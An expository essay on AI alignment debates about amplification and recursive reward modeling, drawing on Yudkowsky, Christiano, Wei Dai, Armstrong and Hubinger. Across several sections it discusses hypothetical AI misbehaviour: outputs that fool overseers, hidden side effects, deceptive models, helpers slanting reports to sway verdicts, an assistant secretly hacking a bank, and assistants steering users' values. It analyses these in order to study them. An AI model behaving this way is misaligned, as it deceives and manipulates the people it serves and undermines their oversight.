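### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 to Christiano's broader plan of capability amplification. In that plan, many copies of a limited assistant work together as a more capable system, which is then used to train the next assistant. Christiano answered many of the objections in detail.

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts can still be misaligned. If thousands of kind people each carry out one step of a computer program that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Christiano agreed. He thought a system becomes misaligned when some process inside it searches for the wrong kind of result. He hoped to start with weak assistants that contain no such search, and to combine them without creating one.

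In one of Yudkowsky's examples, each assistant knows arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but then has to stop. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent an optimization method that requires advanced calculus, unless they were carrying out a larger process that none of them understood. If that process searched for outputs they would approve of, he expected it to find some that fooled them. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the plan. They disagreed about whether hard thinking can be divided into steps that the participants understand, and Christiano wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

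The false marriage proposal in the book-summary project is a small example of what can be lost when a task is divided, but it came from an early model with little context, so it doesn't show that dividing the task must fail.

Yudkowsky raised another objection that applies directly to fixed points. The Go program AlphaGo improved by learning from its own search, but the rules of Go always determined who had won. He compared this with a program that improves its moves by running for longer and is then trained to imitate its own longer runs. With no outside check on whether it was still getting better at Go, the program could settle on mediocre play. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. The hopeful answer therefore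 depends on a claim about human reflection as well as claims about AI.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is much easier to check that a system does what was asked than to check that it does nothing else. A user can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but the same program might secretly send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties, but one that merely seems human could have others that people can't detect.

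Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was realistic either. He wanted a more capable overseer to examine the weaker system's internal reasoning, and he wanted methods for finding the situations where a system is most likely to fail. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

This last objection is more serious for recursive reward modeling than for imitation. Reward training searches for whatever scores well, so it will tend to find hidden flaws that raise the score. The recursion could then settle on what wins approval, or on the models' existing biases, as in the chains of learners that return to their prior.

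Yudkowsky concluded that the plan could not produce a powerful aligned system unless its developers already had one. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but thought that other approaches to alignment faced many of them too, and neither had measurements to settle the matter.

### What correction could lose

Wei Dai raised a different doubt in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). A good translator uses knowledge that they can't put into words and can apply only when they see a whole sentence. Dai thinks being helpful works similarly. People interpret a request using what they know about the person who made it, what that person probably means and what they would find unacceptable. If a system divides the request into small questions, the people who answer them can't use most of this knowledge. Dai expected the result to be an overly literal assistant that misreads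 requests without noticing. Larger pieces would preserve more of the knowledge, but they would also give manipulative text more opportunity to influence the people who read them.

In recursive reward modeling, the user still judges the whole task, so less of this knowledge is lost at the top level. More is lost with helpers that handle small pieces of the task, and with users who see only a page about an 800-page book.

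In the discussion, Dai asked about an assistant that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence. The assistant would be incorrigible only if it did something like hide the theft because it expected the user to object. He thought competent systems could probably avoid such a mistake, and that the mistake would not push them out of the basin. This distinction helps little with target drift, because an honest misunderstanding can distort a verdict as much as deliberate deception can.

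Christiano also warned against assistants that choose whichever action is best according to their current model of the user's values. They should instead take into account that this model is only their best guess. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its user dislikes long novels. If it simply acted on that belief, it might write summaries that dwell on length, whereas taking its uncertainty into account would give it a reason to ask the user or to leave length for the user to judge. A developer could make this a requirement at each level and test for it.

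### Which version of the user to serve

Even an honest assistant that accepts correction can change the person who corrects it. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Dai imagined an assistant that thinks its user ought to value X. It says so openly and offers to present the main arguments for and against. But it misunderstands moral philosophy and gives some types of argument too much weight, and in making the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very persuasive. The user could ask many questions, get an honest answer to each one and still end up wrongly convinced.

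Dai then asked whether the assistant should defer to the original user or the current one. If it should defer to the original user, nothing pulls it back once the current user has changed their mind. If it should defer to the current user, the basin exists, but the assistant can move it.

Christiano chose the current user because he saw no other way to have a basin. He wrote that the goal was for the assistant to change the user's values only in ways the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if they had reflected normally. Dai replied that small errors in understanding which changes the user wants could compound. Many users also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, which would leave the assistant to decide the direction.

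Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems and considered them a lower priority. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will.

This concession matters because target drift is a departure from the *original* user's reflective intent. That intent allows for changes of mind after careful thought, so a user who has changed hasn't necessarily drifted. But correcting toward the current user provides no way to distinguish these considered changes from drift.

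For example, suppose a user would approve 60% of novels and the assistant 70%. At each level, correction moves the assistant halfway toward the user's current view, while the assistance moves the user a tenth of the way toward the assistant's. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64, and they settle at 61.7%. If the assistant instead moves a tenth of the way and the user moves half, the gap shrinks at the same rate but they settle at 68.3%, so growing agreement between them doesn't show which of them moved more.

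A steady bias makes this worse. Suppose the user and assistant both start at 60%. At each level, the assistant moves half of the way toward the user's view, the user moves a tenth of the way toward the assistant's, and training adds 2 points to the assistant's standard. The gap never exceeds 3.3 points, so the correction seems to be working. But the user's view rises by up to a third of a point per level and reaches about 69% after 30 levels. The earlier limit on drift, b/(1 − s), applies only if the user's view stays fixed.

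### The limiting tree

The recursion might also have no clear end point. Hubinger represents recursive reward modeling as an endless tree. The top model is trained to maximize the reward that perfect reward modeling would learn from a person's judgments. That person consults another model, trained the same way on the judgments of a person who consults yet another model, and so on.

HCH is a similar tree, but people do all the thinking in it, so we can reason about its answers by asking what a person would do with good answers to smaller questions. In the recursive reward modeling tree, each person consults a model trained to get high reward, and nobody knows exactly what even one such training run will produce. The result depends on the quality of the feedback, whether the model can make bad work look good, and whether the reward model ends up optimizing for a different objective. The full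 tree contains infinitely many of these training runs. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether the tree would be aligned, and warns that some of its models could be deceptive.

The same features also make the tree potentially more capable than HCH, because its models can come up with ideas no person would have had and can learn long-term strategies. But if each model values the tree's final output differently, Hubinger writes, they could "jockey for control" of it. A helper has no reason to do this if it is rewarded only for the accuracy of its own report, but it may learn to slant that report if its reward depends on what the user finally decides.

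Suppose two helpers each score a novel from 0 to 100, and the user averages their scores. Both would honestly say 60, but training has led one to push the average toward 80 and the other toward 40. Starting from 60, each responds to the other's last score. They move to 100 and 20, then to 100 and 0, where neither can go further and the average stays at 50. They end up there whatever the honest score was, so the final verdict contains no information about the novel.

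An attentive user would notice scores of 100 and 0 and investigate, but slanted written reports would be harder to spot. Hubinger presents competition as a possibility, not a prediction. The danger is smaller if developers can verify that each model considers only its own task. This may be harder to verify in recursive reward modeling than in imitation because reward training can favor longer-term strategies.

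HCH may have more than one fixed point. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that one could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. Christiano replied that many solutions can exist when chains of questions need not end, and that ruling out the bad ones takes work. In the simplest case, Hugh asks the machine whether a novel is good and repeats its answer. Both "yes" and "no" are then consistent answers for the whole tree.

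The problem disappears if Hugh always responds the same way to the same information and passes on only smaller questions, so that every chain of questions ends. He answers the smallest questions alone, those answers determine his answers to the next-smallest, and so on up to the original question. Recursive reward modeling has this structure when each helper's task is simpler than the one it helps to judge, but can lose it if one model fills all the roles.

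The endless tree matters less in a recursion with only three to five levels, where the team needs to know whether the last system's standard is acceptable and can examine it directly. But if no ideal standard exists, the team can't assume that each extra level brings the system's standard closer to one.

### When assistance shapes the approval

Asking the user whether they endorse the settled standard can mislead, because the assistance may have changed how they judge. Armstrong compares such an assistant to the valet of an aging billionaire. The billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He doesn't have time for all the albums, so the valet can influence his choice by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top.

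In another version, the billionaire wants to give to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasize administrative costs, appeal to his emotions or steer him toward a particular cause. All of these fit the billionaire's initial ideas, but each could leave him with different values. He might then judge the valet's teaching by those values and find it excellent.

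An assisted user's approval can be weak evidence that the recursion has reached the user's reflective intent. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that it has, and that an assisted user would approve the standard 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it had drifted. By Bayes' rule, approval would raise the team's probability only to 51%. If a well-informed person who had never used the assistants would approve 90% of the time if the recursion had reached that intent and 30% of the time if it had drifted, that person's approval would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

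Disapproval from the assisted user is more informative than approval. With the same numbers, it happens 5% of the time in the good case and 10% in the bad one, so it lowers the probability of the good case from 50% to 33%. A team should therefore take assisted users' complaints seriously, even if it gives their praise little weight.

Using HCH as the standard is also circular. In Christiano's best case, practical versions of HCH agree with a person's enlightened judgment, but one of his examples of how to assess that judgment is HCH itself. If HCH contained an answer that brainwashed its readers, those readers would presumably approve of that answer too.

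Asking for approval earlier is one partial remedy. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested in reply to Armstrong that an assistant could list the ways it might persuade the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. In a recursion, the original user could state before the first level which kinds of influence are acceptable. For instance, they might accept new facts and counterarguments, but not repetition, flattery or a one-sided choice of examples. Later assistance can't have shaped that statement, but users may not foresee which methods of influence will matter.

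### Two honest chains with different end points

Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. This assumption is harder to interpret if reflection could lead the same user to several different views. The billionaire's vague idea of a good charity might develop in several directions, even if no one lied to him.

Suppose a user rates novels on originality and readability and initially gives each a weight of 50%. One good argument for lowering the weight of originality to 30% is that many readers abandon difficult books. A good argument for raising it to 70% is that some of the most valued novels confused their first readers. When the user hears an argument for a weight within 25 percentage points of their current one, they move halfway toward it. They find arguments for more distant weights unconvincing.

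In one recursion, the assistant starts with the argument for readability, and the weight on originality falls from 50% to 40%. The argument for originality supports a weight of 70%, which is now 30 points away, so the user rejects it. At later levels, the assistants present both arguments again, and the weight falls to 35%, then 32.5%, and approaches 30%. In another recursion, the assistant starts with the argument for originality. The weight rises to 60%, the user rejects the argument for readability, and the weight approaches 70%.

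Both recursions use the same true statements, and both settle. They still disagree about which of these novels is better:

| Novel | Originality | Readability | Score with 30% on originality | Score with 70% on originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 62 | 78 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 71 | 59 |

A test for contraction could miss a second fixed point. Two recursions that start with weights of 35% and 40% will move closer together, which looks like evidence for a single fixed point, but two that start at 45% and 55% will move apart if each assistant begins with the argument nearer to the user's current view.

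The user in this example makes an obvious mistake by dismissing arguments too far from their current view. If they gave both arguments full weight together, they would stay at 50%. Part of the disagreement is therefore distortion, which the assistants could reduce by presenting opposing arguments side by side and returning to the ones the user rejected. Some disagreement might remain even then, because a careful reader could find both positions reasonable and have no further reason to prefer one. In that case, reflective intent would not determine a single weight, and disagreement between the two recursions would not by itself mean that either had drifted.

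Christiano expected a good assistant to be cautious about irreversible commitments and about changing its user's values, just as its user would be. That seems sensible when honest reflection has several end points. Dai doubted that caution would be enough if AI sped up other fields much more than moral philosophy, since people might then have to make important decisions before thinking them through.

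### Evidence for each answer

A team could compare parallel chains and ask outside judges about the points on which the standard changed. These judges would be informed people who had never used the assistants and had full access to the material. The results would support different answers:

| Answer | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reflective intent | Chains with different assistants and base models settle together, and outside judges endorse the changes after hearing both sides | Outside judges reject the changes, or the settling point depends on the base model |
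| A different target | Chains settle on something outside judges reject, and changing the base model or reward moves it while the users stay the same | The settling point follows differences between users and stays put when the models change |
| Nothing stable or well defined | Verdicts keep changing, or chains stay apart after their users have studied each other's arguments | Those users converge once they have the same information and enough time |

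None of these results would be conclusive alone. Chains can agree because their assistants share a bias, and outside judges have blind spots too. Users may still disagree after exchanging arguments because reflective intent is indefinite, or because one of them is still making a mistake. To tell which, the team could give the arguments to new judges in random order. If the new judges divide by which argument they heard first, order is part of the cause. If they agree regardless of order, one of the original users was probably still making a mistake.

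The answer may also differ between parts of the same standard. Suppose the outside judges endorse 19 of 20 changes about plot holes but only 4 of 20 that reward length, and remain evenly split over originality after a long discussion. The team could keep the new treatment of plot holes, remove the preference for length, and let the original user decide how much weight to give originality.
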